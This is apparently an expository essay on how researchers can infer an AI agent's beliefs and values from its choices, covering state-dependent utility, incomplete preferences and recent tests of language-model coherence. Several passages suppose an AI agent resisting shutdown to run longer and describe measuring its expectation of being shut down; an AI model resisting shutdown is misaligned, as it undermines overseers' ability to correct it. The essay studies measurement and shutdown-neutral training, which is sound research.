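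Jeffrey's theory has other drawbacks for an observer. Elliott points out that its preferences are a kind of desire, whereas Savage's are close to dispositions to choose, so they are easier to observe. Almost all the theorems for agents that don't maximise expected utility also use Savage's framework. But Bradley argues that the two theories are compatible parts of a larger one. A Savage act is a bundle of conditionals, such as "if it rains, I get 100 hours, and if it doesn't, I get none", while Jeffrey's averages apply to propositions joined by "or". A researcher can therefore measure a model's credence in rain with bets, and ask it in words whether it expects to follow an instruction.

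## Do stakes that vary with the state distort the measured beliefs?

A bet measures an agent's credence in rain only if the prize is worth as much to the agent when it rains as when it stays dry. An agent has *state-dependent utility* if the same prize is worth more to it in some states than in others. An observer who overlooks this will attribute part of the effect of the agent's values to its beliefs.

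Suppose a relief agency uses an AI agent to place water tanks before a storm. The storm will hit either the north or the south of a region, and a tank is useful only where the storm hits. The agent is always willing to give up two southern tanks for one northern tank. At least two interpretations fit:

| | Credence in north | Value of a tank there | Credence in south | Value of a tank there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
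| It expects the storm in the north | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| It cares more about the north | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

On both, credence multiplied by value is twice as large for the north, and the agent's choices depend only on these products. An observer can start from any interpretation that fits, replace its credences with any others above zero, and set

new utility in a state = (old credence / new credence) × old utility.

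Every act then has the same expected utility as before. Even a credence of 0.01 in the north fits the agent's trades if the agent values a northern tank 198 times as much as a southern one. The observer can therefore choose every credence, whereas Jeffrey's ranking left only one number undetermined.

It follows, as Baccelli (2021) notes in *Expected Utility in 3D*, that an observer could assign the same credences to every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms, however differently they bet. Optimists and pessimists would then share all their beliefs and differ only in their values. Baccelli adds that choices reveal more about values than about beliefs, because the new utilities keep the order of outcomes within each state and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. That is enough for most economists, but the relief agency would surely also want to know whether its agent cares more about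 people in the north, which can't be determined from this information.

This matters if the agency wants to use the agent's forecast to decide where to send ambulances, but not if it only wants to predict where the agent will put the tanks. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the example of a local expert on a foreign election. She is convinced that a certain candidate will win, but she hates him so much that no prize would mean anything to her if he did. She therefore won't bet on him, and anyone who infers her forecast from her bets will wrongly conclude that she expects him to lose.

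### Mr Smith's wife

The *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) raises this problem. In the case that decision theorists have drawn from the correspondence, Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. An observer offers Mr Smith bets on the operation to find out how likely he thinks it is to succeed. But he may value money differently if his wife dies.

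Savage replied that the observer should describe the outcomes more fully, as "$50 and she is alive" or "$50 and she is dead". This brings back impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and she is alive" even if the operation kills her. Baccelli also objects that describing outcomes this way rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health. Savage conceded that the problem Aumann had raised was serious, but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas 2023). Aumann had no less vulnerable alternative to offer, since his objection applies equally to the theorem that he and Frank Anscombe had published in 1963.

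Baccelli works out four ways Mr Smith might react to his wife's death. In all four, x dollars have utility x if she lives.

| Reaction | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His credence in her death | What his bets show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: he takes fewer risks | √x | 1/2 | Which event he bets on depends on the prize |
| Ascetic: he renounces money | −x | 1/3 | He prefers less money if she dies |
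| Devastated: nothing matters to him | The same for every x | 1/2 | A credence of 0 in her death |
| Downhearted: he enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | A credence of 1/3 in her death |

The cautious husband violates P4, Savage's axiom that the size of the prize should not affect which event an agent bets on. Suppose he has credence 0.1 in an event that can happen only if his wife lives. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on this event than on her death, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. The ascetic husband violates P3, which requires an agent to rank outcomes the same way whatever happens. An observer can detect both violations from the husbands' choices.

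The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of Savage's axioms, yet the observer infers a precise credence that is wrong. Consistency tests such as Echenique and Saito's can therefore detect only some kinds of state-dependent utility. Training a language model to choose consistently, as Andrews suggests, might even make the problem harder to detect. It could remove the violations that would have revealed the problem, while leaving the model's utility for prizes twice as high in one state as in another.

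### Dollars or yen

Savage's theorem yields a single credence function because it is restricted to interpretations on which each outcome has the same utility in every state. His axioms guarantee that one such interpretation exists, but no axiom about preferences between acts could show that it is the true one.

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used a currency example to show how much the measured beliefs depend on this restriction. A dollar is worth 100 yen in the first of three states, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. An agent values small sums in proportion to their size and is indifferent between three bets, each of which pays one dollar in a different state. If a dollar has the same utility in every state, the agent must think the three states equally likely.

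An observer who keeps her accounts in yen would describe the same offers as 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. If a yen has the same utility in every state, the agent's indifference means that

100 × p₁ = 125 × p₂ = 150 × p₃,

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are its credences in the three states. They must add up to 1, so the agent now seems to think the first state likelier than the third:

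| State | Yen per dollar | Credence if dollars are constant | Credence if yen are constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.333 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 125 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.333 | 0.270 |

The agent's behaviour is the same in both columns, which is why the economist Edi Karni calls state-independent utility a convention. The observer could look at what the agent buys to find out which currency it really cares about. But the prices of those purchases might differ between states in both currencies, and then neither column would be right. Researchers who test AI agents face the same choice when they decide whether to offer prizes in dollars, tokens or hours of computing time. In some cases the choice of unit may even determine whether the agent appears to have state-independent utility at all, because this can depend on which acts count as constant (Hill 2009, *When is there state independence?*).

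Ramsey's method has the same weakness. Its first step infers a credence of 1/2 in heads from an agent's indifference between two opposite bets on a coin. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) shows that a credence of 1/3 fits this indifference just as well if prizes are worth twice as much to the agent when the coin lands heads. Such differences in value are a real possibility for events that change what a prize is good for, such as the cancellation of an agent's project, though they are implausible for an ordinary coin. Decision theorists have proposed several ways to deal with this problem.

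### Adding lotteries

Anscombe and Aumann let the prize in each state be a lottery with known probabilities. The relief agent might be offered "a 30% chance of an extra truck if the storm hits the north, and a tank if it hits the south". The agent's ranking of lotteries within one state determines its utilities in that state, up to scale and zero point, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A further axiom requires the agent to rank lotteries the same way in every state, so that its utilities in any two states can differ only in scale and zero point.

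This method would be easy to try on a language model, because the theorem needs only a few states and a random number generator can run the lotteries. It would also detect agents like the cautious and ascetic husbands, whose rankings of lotteries change with the state.

But to derive credences from this, Anscombe and Aumann have to assume that the scales are the same in every state, which is the assumption in dispute. The relief agent may rank all lotteries over tanks and trucks in the same order wherever the storm hits, and still care twice as much about them when it hits the north. The lotteries simplify Savage's method but don't make it better at separating beliefs from values.

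### Supposing different odds

In 1983 Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed also using the choices that an agent would make if the states had given probabilities. Suppose a researcher tells the relief agent to assume that the storm is equally likely to hit the north and the south. Its own forecast should then have no effect on its choices. If it trades tanks one for one under this assumption, it values them equally in both places, and its original two-for-one trades imply a credence of 2/3 that the storm will hit the north. If it still gives up two southern tanks for a northern one, it values northern tanks twice as much, and its credence is 1/2.

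These choices are hard to collect from people, because someone who expects the storm in the north can't easily act as though she didn't. With a language model, the researcher only has to add a sentence to the prompt. The experiment assumes that the model fully accepts the stated odds and that its values don't change when it does. But the model might move only part of the way. If its own credence is 2/3 and it moves halfway to a stated probability of 1/2, it will trade 1.4 southern tanks for a northern one, and the researcher will calculate a credence of about 0.59 instead of 2/3.

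The researcher can check whether the model accepts the odds she states by stating several different ones. If it does, tripling the odds of a storm in the north should triple the number of southern tanks it will give up for a northern one. A model that moves only halfway from its own odds to the stated ones fails this test. However, a model that treats the stated odds as further evidence, and multiplies its own odds by them, also triples the number, so it passes. If she tells this model that the odds are even, it keeps its own odds of two to one and still gives up two southern tanks for one northern tank. She then wrongly concludes that it values northern tanks twice as much as southern ones.

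In a related method by Karni and Schmeidler, the researcher asks for comparisons across states, such as whether Mr Smith would prefer "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed". Baccelli argues that such comparisons go beyond choice, because an agent chooses with the beliefs it has and cannot choose between having one set of beliefs and another. A language model will readily answer such questions, but the researcher then relies on what it says about its values as well as on what it chooses.

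### Betting on something else

Tsakas uses ordinary bets but changes what they are about. In his example, which resembles Mr Smith's, a man is paralysed, and his wife is indifferent between buying and not buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover within a year. If money were worth the same to her either way, we could infer that her credence in his recovery is 0.90. But she would enjoy the money far more if he recovered, so this figure is unreliable.

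Now suppose her husband is in a drug trial, in which a coin toss determines whether he gets the drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he got. The observer can therefore offer her bets on the drug that pay only if he recovers, and others that pay only if he doesn't. All the prizes in one set of bets come in the same state of health, so it makes no difference how much money is worth to her in that state. Suppose these bets show that her credence that he got the drug is 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he doesn't. Her overall credence that he got the drug must be 0.50, because of the coin. If p is her credence in his recovery,

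0.80 × p + 0.40 × (1 − p) = 0.50,

so p = 0.25. This includes the benefit she expects from the drug. To remove it, the observer works out her credence that he recovers on the placebo. Her credence that he both recovers and got the placebo is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05, and her credence in the placebo is 0.50, so the answer is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. The ordinary bet had suggested 0.90. For both results to be right, money must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

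Tsakas calls the drug a *proxy*. A suitable proxy has a known probability, is connected in the agent's mind with the event of interest, and makes no difference to the agent once it knows whether that event has happened. The observer must also be able to remove the proxy's effect on the agent's credence, as the placebo group allows here. The agent's choices can rule out a proxy but can never prove that one is suitable. Tsakas compares using a proxy to using instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption about the variable they care about with a plausible one about another variable.

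The method needs few questions, so a researcher could easily try it on an AI agent, but it is sensitive to error. If the wife's 0.80 had been 0.75, the result would have been 0.14 instead of 0.10, and if her 0.40 had been 0.45, it would have been 0.06.

A suitable proxy can also be hard to find. Tsakas also suggests using a prediction that is equally likely to come from an expert or a charlatan. The relief agency could tell its agent that a forecast favours the north, and that a coin toss decided whether a tested weather model or a random generator produced it. But if the agent thinks the weather model was more likely than the generator to favour the north, the forecast itself is evidence that the model produced it. The agent's credence that the model produced it is then no longer 0.50, and the calculation fails.

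A proxy doesn't help if the agent doesn't care about prizes in one of the states. Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely an AI agent thinks it is that its operators will shut it down. If the agent doesn't care about anything that happens after a shutdown, then, like the devastated husband, it has no reason to prefer one bet that pays in that state to another. Baccelli notes that hypothetical choices don't reveal the husband's credence either, though they do show that he chooses as he does because he is indifferent to money if his wife dies, not because he is certain she will live.

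### Letting the agent change the odds

Savage's method assumes that the agent cannot affect which state occurs. The economist Jacques Drèze argued from 1961 onwards that an observer can learn more from an agent that can affect it. Suppose the danger in the relief agent's region is a flood, and the agent can open a gate that moves some of the risk from the north to the south. The researcher adjusts the number of tanks in each place until the agent is indifferent to whether the gate is open. She then adds one tank in the north, so the agent would rather have the flood there, and adds tanks in the south until it is indifferent again. If this takes one tank, the agent values tanks equally in both places, and if it takes two, the agent values a northern tank twice as much as a southern one. The agent's forecast doesn't affect this ratio, so the researcher can combine the ratio with the original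 trades to calculate the forecast.

Drèze and Aldo Rustichini later claimed that choices can separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities only when the agent has some influence of this kind. Baccelli disputes this, arguing that the assumptions under which influence is enough to separate them also make it unnecessary. Influence can also make bets misleading. An archer who stands to win $100 for missing the target may miss on purpose, so his bet on a miss doesn't show that he doubts his aim. Baccelli shows that an agent that believes it has influence may still satisfy all of Savage's axioms, if differences in how burdensome it finds its acts cancel out the acts' effects on the odds. An observer could then measure its credences without realising that they depend on what it does.

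A researcher can build a simulated floodgate in an afternoon, but the experiment assumes that the agent believes the gate works and cares about using it only for the results. The second assumption is doubtful for a model that has learned to avoid causing harm. Such a model may refuse to send a flood towards anyone, whatever it believes and however many tanks are there.

Drèze's idea suits the shutdown question better, because operators can control shutdowns, unlike storms. They could let the agent choose between leaving the decision to them and leaving it to a lottery with a known chance of shutdown. If the agent is indifferent between the two when that chance is 10%, its credence that the operators would shut it down is 0.10. This works even if no prize matters to the agent after a shutdown, as long as it cares whether it is shut down.

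However, this works only if the agent dislikes both kinds of shutdown equally. It might expect the operators to shut it down only if its project had already failed, when it would have little left to lose, whereas the lottery could stop a project that was going well. It would then accept the lottery only at a lower chance of shutdown, so the researcher would underestimate its credence. She would also underestimate the credence of an agent that preferred to leave such decisions to its operators.

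## Incomplete preferences: a set of beliefs and values instead of one

The methods described so far assume that an agent faced with any two options either prefers one or values them equally. But someone may sensibly be torn between a career in law and one in music, without preferring either or valuing them equally. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that utility theory doesn't need this assumption. Without it, an observer usually gets a set of possible beliefs and values instead of a single answer.

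### Having no preference and being indifferent

Suppose the relief agency asks its AI agent to choose between a clinic for the north and a school for the south, and the agent prefers neither. It may value them equally, or it may have no ranking of the two. To find out, the agency can add a small bonus to the clinic, such as a box of bandages. An agent that valued the two equally would now prefer the clinic with the bandages, so if the agent still has no preference, it did not value them equally.

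The agency can distinguish a gap in the agent's preferences from a failure to notice small differences by adding the bandages to each option in turn. Suppose the agent notices only differences in utility greater than 1, and the bandages add 2 to either option. If adding them to the clinic doesn't settle the choice, the school must have been better than the clinic by at least 1. Adding them to the school instead would then put it at least 3 ahead, which the agent would notice. So if neither addition settles the choice, the agent has a gap in its preferences.

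*A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) gives a more general definition of indifference. An agent is indifferent between two options only if replacing one with the other, even as a prize in a lottery, never affects whether it has a preference. The bonus test is a simple case. The agent prefers the clinic with bandages to the clinic alone but not to the school, so it is not indifferent between the clinic and the school.

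Some researchers want AI agents to have gaps in their preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, and to choose at random between different lengths. Such an agent should have no reason to resist shutdown in order to run for longer. Indifference between lengths would not be enough, because an indifferent agent would try to avoid shutdown whenever a longer history had a slightly better result. In simple grid worlds, the trained agents came close to the intended behaviour.

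### What forced choices hide

If the agency insists on an answer, the agent will name the clinic or the school, and the record will look the same whether it had a preference or not. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) raises this objection to forced comparisons in general. It applies even to rankings that predict choices well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers made seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a single utility ranking to each model's choices in each of four domains. The rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices on average, but the models had no way to leave a pair unranked.

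Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) asked 24 language models which of two values mattered more, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models gave one of these two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. This is good evidence that forced choices exaggerate how much models prefer one value to another in the abstract. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are incomplete, because a model with a complete ranking of detailed cases could still reasonably say that the choice between truthfulness and privacy depends on the case.

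Models may also fail to recognise gaps in preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on a given set of preferences that left some bundles of goods incomparable. Two models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", though they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. A model that misses gaps in preferences it has just read may well miss gaps in its own.

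Experiments on people suggest that letting subjects defer a choice helps identify their preferences. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), most subjects who sometimes deferred were better described by a model with consistent but incomplete preferences than by one with complete preferences. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Rigotti asked people about monetary gambles. About 40% reported gaps in their preferences, and forcing subjects to choose produced more inconsistencies and reversals.

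### What repeated sampling shows

If a researcher asks a model the same question 100 times and it picks the clinic 50 times, the even split alone does not show why. The model may be indifferent or undecided. It may also be trying out different options, as Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) point out in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*.

The bonus test helps here too. Suppose the model picks the clinic with bandages over the plain clinic 90% of the time. If its answers came from a single ranking plus independent random noise, it would also pick the clinic with bandages over the school at least 90% of the time. This requirement is called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If the model picks the clinic with bandages over the school only 55% of the time, no such ranking explains its answers.

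Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this requirement on seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, people in moral dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case, they violated the requirement more than noise could explain. The violations remained when the wording and the order of the options were held constant.

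Chawla and colleagues favour the explanation that each answer comes from one of several complete rankings, as when a researcher pools the answers of two personas. A model that ranked the clinic far above the school on half its runs and far below it on the rest would fail the bonus test, even though it was never undecided. The rankings need not reflect values, since several rankings also fitted one model's answers about city populations better than a single ranking did. The noise might also vary from pair to pair, because a clinic with bandages is easier to compare with a plain clinic than with a school.

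A researcher can look for several rankings by asking the model for many choices in each conversation. If the model uses one ranking throughout a conversation, the conversations in which it picks the clinic over the school should also be the ones in which it picks the clinic over the school with bandages. But this pattern could also appear because the model makes its later answers consistent with its earlier ones.

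A consistent answer also doesn't prove that the model has a preference. An undecided model might always choose whichever option sounds safer, and swapping the order of the options would not reveal that.

### Gaps in beliefs and gaps in values

Without the completeness assumption, representation theorems describe an agent by a set of credence-utility pairs. The agent prefers one option to another when every pair in the set gives the first a higher expected utility. When the pairs disagree, the agent has no preference between the options.

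In Truman Bewley's 1986 model, an agent has one utility function and many credence functions. Suppose an AI agent is offered a bet that pays one credit if E happens. It buys the bet at any price below 0.3, sells it at any price above 0.6, and declines to trade in between. If each credit is worth the same to the agent and its credence in E is p, buying at price x gains p − x on average and selling gains x − p. The agent's behaviour fits a set of credences from 0.3 to 0.6. At a price of 0.45, buying gains an average of 0.15 on the highest credence and loses an average of 0.15 on the lowest, so the agent has no preference between buying and doing nothing. An agent with a single credence of 0.45 would buy at 0.44 and sell at 0.46.

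A gap in the agent's preferences does not determine what it does, so Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent keeps to the status quo unless it prefers something else. This explains why the agent declines to trade. But other agents would make the same choices. One has a single credence of 0.45 and dislikes making any trade as much as losing 0.15 credits. Another has the same set of credences as Bewley's agent but judges each option by whichever credence is least favourable to it, so its ranking of the options is complete.

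The researcher can tell these agents apart by making them choose between two gifts: the bet, or a certain number of credits.

| Agent | Which gift it takes |
|---|---|
| Credence of 0.45, dislikes trading | The bet if the alternative is below 0.45 credits, the credits if it is above |
| Judges by the least favourable credence | The bet if the alternative is below 0.3 credits, the credits if it is above |
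| Has a gap | The bet below 0.3 credits, the credits above 0.6, and possibly either in between |

*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) reports an experiment with human subjects designed to distinguish Bewley's incomplete preferences from complete ones. About half of the subjects chose as a version of Bewley's model predicts, and mistakes did not explain the pattern.

*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) considers lotteries with known probabilities, so any gaps in the agent's preferences come from its values. Suppose the relief agent prefers a clinic to a truck and a truck to nothing, and set the utility of a clinic at 1 and of getting nothing at 0. Suppose also that it compares the truck with a lottery that yields a clinic or otherwise nothing. It prefers the truck when the chance of a clinic is below 20%, prefers the lottery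 when the chance is above 70%, and has no preference in between. The truck's utility then ranges from 0.2 to 0.7.

They prove that preferences over lotteries have a representation of this kind if they satisfy the usual independence axiom and a continuity condition. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two others does not change their ranking. The set is unique in roughly the way a single utility function is when preferences are complete, so giving up completeness does not make the result arbitrary. The observer can change the scale and zero point of each function, or add averages of functions already in the set, without changing the preferences.

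A single utility function can still agree with every preference the agent has. In the example, a function that gives the truck utility 0.5 does this. But it also ranks the truck above a 40% chance of a clinic, where the agent has no preference, and nobody could tell from the function that this preference is missing. If a model fills the gaps in its preferences by following such a function whenever it has to choose, a researcher will find that a single ranking fits its choices very well.

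An observer can often tell whether a gap in an agent's preferences comes from its beliefs or its values. If the agent can rank all lotteries with known chances but not bets on an event E, its credence in E is unsettled. If it cannot rank some of those lotteries, its values are unsettled. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) identifies a weaker form of completeness which guarantees that beliefs and values are not both unsettled. Nielsen and Rigotti found that gaps in people's preferences came more from tastes than from beliefs.

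### Why beliefs and values may not separate

An agent's beliefs and values may both be unsettled. Seidenfeld and colleagues represent such an agent by a set of pairs, each with its own credence function and utility function. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) give further axioms for this case in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*. Splitting the set into a list of possible beliefs and a list of possible values can lose information.

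Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, discusses an example with two pairs. To make it concrete, suppose the research agent gives 100 hours of computing time utility 1 and no hours utility 0. On the first pair, it has credence 0.1 in rain and gives a storage upgrade utility 0.1. On the second, the numbers are 0.3 and 0.4. The agent can have the upgrade, or an 80% chance of a bet that pays 100 hours if it rains:

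| Credence in rain | Utility of the upgrade | Expected utility of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (first pair) | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 (second pair) | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 (mixed pair) | 0.1 | 0.24 |

Both of the agent's pairs favour the upgrade, so it prefers the upgrade. An observer who listed credences and utilities separately would also count the mixed pair, which favours the gamble, and so would wrongly conclude that the agent has no preference.

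She cannot fill in the points between the two pairs either. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that if two people differ in both beliefs and values but agree on the order of at least two prizes, only their own two pairs fit all the preferences they share. This is because the value of an upgrade received only if it rains is the credence in rain multiplied by the utility of the upgrade. That value is 0.01 on the first pair and 0.12 on the second, which average 0.065. But a pair halfway between them has credence 0.2 and utility 0.25, which gives only 0.05. The halfway pair therefore reverses some preferences that both people share.

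Gaps in preferences also make state-dependent utility harder to handle. Nau shows that the usual state-independence axiom has less effect when the agent ranks fewer prizes. The axiom guarantees that at least one pair with state-independent utilities fits the preferences, but the set can also include state-dependent interpretations that no mixture of state-independent pairs would produce. A stronger axiom rules these out.

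### An unsettled agent or an uninformed observer

A set of credences from 0.3 to 0.6 may mean that an agent has not made up its mind about E, or that an observer has asked it too few questions. If the observer knows only that the agent bought at 0.3 and sold at 0.6, the agent's credence could be exactly 0.41. Nau lists both partial information about an agent and limits on the agent's own judgement as reasons to drop completeness, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

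The practical difference is that more questions should reduce an observer's ignorance. If the agent buys at 0.45, its credence is at least 0.45, and she can try 0.525 next. Ten questions that each halve the range would narrow it from 0.3 to about 0.0003. But if the agent declines at 0.45 however she words the offer, the range stays the same.

The set may narrow more slowly when there are many unknowns. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) treats the weights that 80 human evaluators gave to different qualities of a text as unknown, and uses up to eight of each evaluator's comparisons to rule some weights out. The remaining weights settled only 110 of 4,847 further comparisons, not counting those already clear because one text was at least as good in every respect. So a wide set of possible weights after a few questions doesn't show that the evaluators were undecided.

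Forced choices narrow the range whether or not the agent has a definite credence, so the researcher should repeat the procedure in fresh conversations, starting from different prices. An agent with a definite credence should end near the same number each time, while an agent without one might end at 0.35 in one conversation and 0.52 in another. Noise would also spread the results, and the researcher can estimate how much by running the same procedure on an event with a known chance, such as drawing a red ball from an urn with 45 red balls out of 100. A much wider spread for E would suggest that the agent has no definite credence in E, or that its credence differs between conversations.

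The researcher can ignore the difference between the two readings if she only needs a bound on the credence, but it matters if she wants to predict what the agent will do at a price of 0.45. A settled agent has a definite preference that she hasn't discovered yet, while an unsettled agent's choice may depend on the wording of the offer or on which option it already has.

The hardest case is an unsettled agent that always settles on a number in the same way, for example by using the midpoint of its range whenever it has to choose. It would buy at 0.44 and sell at 0.46 in every conversation, just like an agent with a credence of 0.45. If having a credence consists in choosing this way, the agent has a credence of 0.45. If choices are only evidence of credences, the researcher would have to find out whether the system computes a range before it settles on a number, and she can't learn that from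 its forced choices.

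## Incoherent choices: error, or different values?

An agent can have gaps in its preferences without contradicting itself, but language models do contradict themselves, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function fits such choices exactly. To say what a model values, an observer therefore has to treat some of its choices as mistakes, and needs a reason for treating those choices, rather than others, that way. How much this matters depends partly on how often models contradict themselves.

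### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a utility to each outcome. Their formula lets an outcome's utility vary randomly around an average from one answer to the next:

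probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies, and Φ turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If σ is 1 for both outcomes and the model picks x 76% of the time, their average utilities differ by 1. Ramsey measured the gaps between utilities with gambles, whereas this formula infers them from how consistently the model chooses.

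The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, while coin tosses would make 25% circular. Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries among the options. As models grew, the utility fitted to a lottery came closer to the expected utility of its prizes. This is better evidence than the lack of circular triples, because two ways of measuring the gaps in utility roughly agreed.

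Andrews calls the strength of this finding contested because a later test found far more incoherence. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 statements from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers a better version of A to A itself, it should also prefer that better version to B. So as a statement becomes more desirable, the model should never choose it less often over the same unrelated statement.

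Sixteen model configurations met this standard in an average of only 59.5% of cases. The table gives results for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with reasoning, where the model writes out its thinking before it answers, and without it.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
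| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning usually helped, though not for GLM-4.5. The full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 Mini. The models could identify which versions were better. When GPT-5.4 without reasoning directly compared two versions of the same statement, it picked the better one 99% of the time.

The test is strict, since one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure. Most of the curves still rose overall, so the results are compatible with a rough ranking with many local contradictions. The test can also be too easy to pass, because a model that chooses every version equally often never shows a dip. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but how often it chose a statement rose reliably with the statement's quality in only 58% of cases, the lowest figure for any model. Its score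 therefore probably overstates its coherence.

### Where the contradictions appear

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested six axioms on 12 models that answered without reasoning. The models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. For each model, between 86% and 100% of the tested chains of preference were transitive.

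The models did much worse when the researchers added a third portfolio that was inferior to both of the others. Adding such an option should not affect how strongly a model prefers one of the original two. On a scale where 1 means no effect, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the 12 models nearly always chose by position.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models choose by position to express indifference when forced to choose. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. This explanation is convincing for options of nearly equal value, and it justifies averaging a model's answers over the two orders.

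*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models from several families satisfied them more often when they reasoned first. With reasoning, the small model Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly according to expected monetary value. But some of the tests gave the model a clear goal, so part of the improvement may come from better arithmetic rather than more settled preferences.

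Moral choices look less orderly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and avoiding physical harm. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all. The models answered without reasoning. In 36 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. The model followed such a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight sets. A mixture of several rankings fitted 13 sets.

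Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets. Four of the five models now had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of them, this ranking matched none of the individual sets. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| How often the model calls the first violation worse | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
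| Harm or unfairness | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Unfairness or disloyalty | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Harm or disloyalty | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The majority choices form a cycle in both sets, but the pooled averages rank harm worst, then unfairness, then disloyalty. So pooling can hide incoherent choices, as well as make two personas with consistent rankings look incoherent.

Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. A model that found all the violations about equally bad and favoured whichever came first could behave like this, so averaging over the two orders may be reasonable. Averaging over levels of severity is harder to justify, because a model might have good reason to rank a mild betrayal differently from a grave one.

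Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) ran the most recent test, on current models, in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*. They asked whether any mixture of fixed rankings could produce a model's choices. In their sample prompt, the model buys one Apple Watch for itself from a list with sizes, colours and prices. Under a mixture of rankings, adding a watch to the list can make the others less likely to be chosen, but never more likely. If a model bought a certain watch 30% of the time from a list of two and 45% of the time after a third was added, no mixture of rankings could produce its choices.

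Chang and colleagues found that no mixture of rankings fitted the choices of either GPT-6 Luna or DeepSeek V4 Flash, and that GPT-6 Luna's choices were further from fitting one. This is evidence that a model's inconsistency doesn't come entirely from several personas, each with its own ranking, unless the list of options affects which persona answers.

### What a fitted utility function leaves open

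A utility function that closely fits an AI system's choices predicts similar choices, but it does not explain the ones it gets wrong. If it predicts 94% of the choices correctly, the other 6% may be random errors, or they may all concern one subject on which the system has quite different values.

A good fit also doesn't show that the model works towards the outcomes it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, researchers fitted rankings to seven models' choices and also asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

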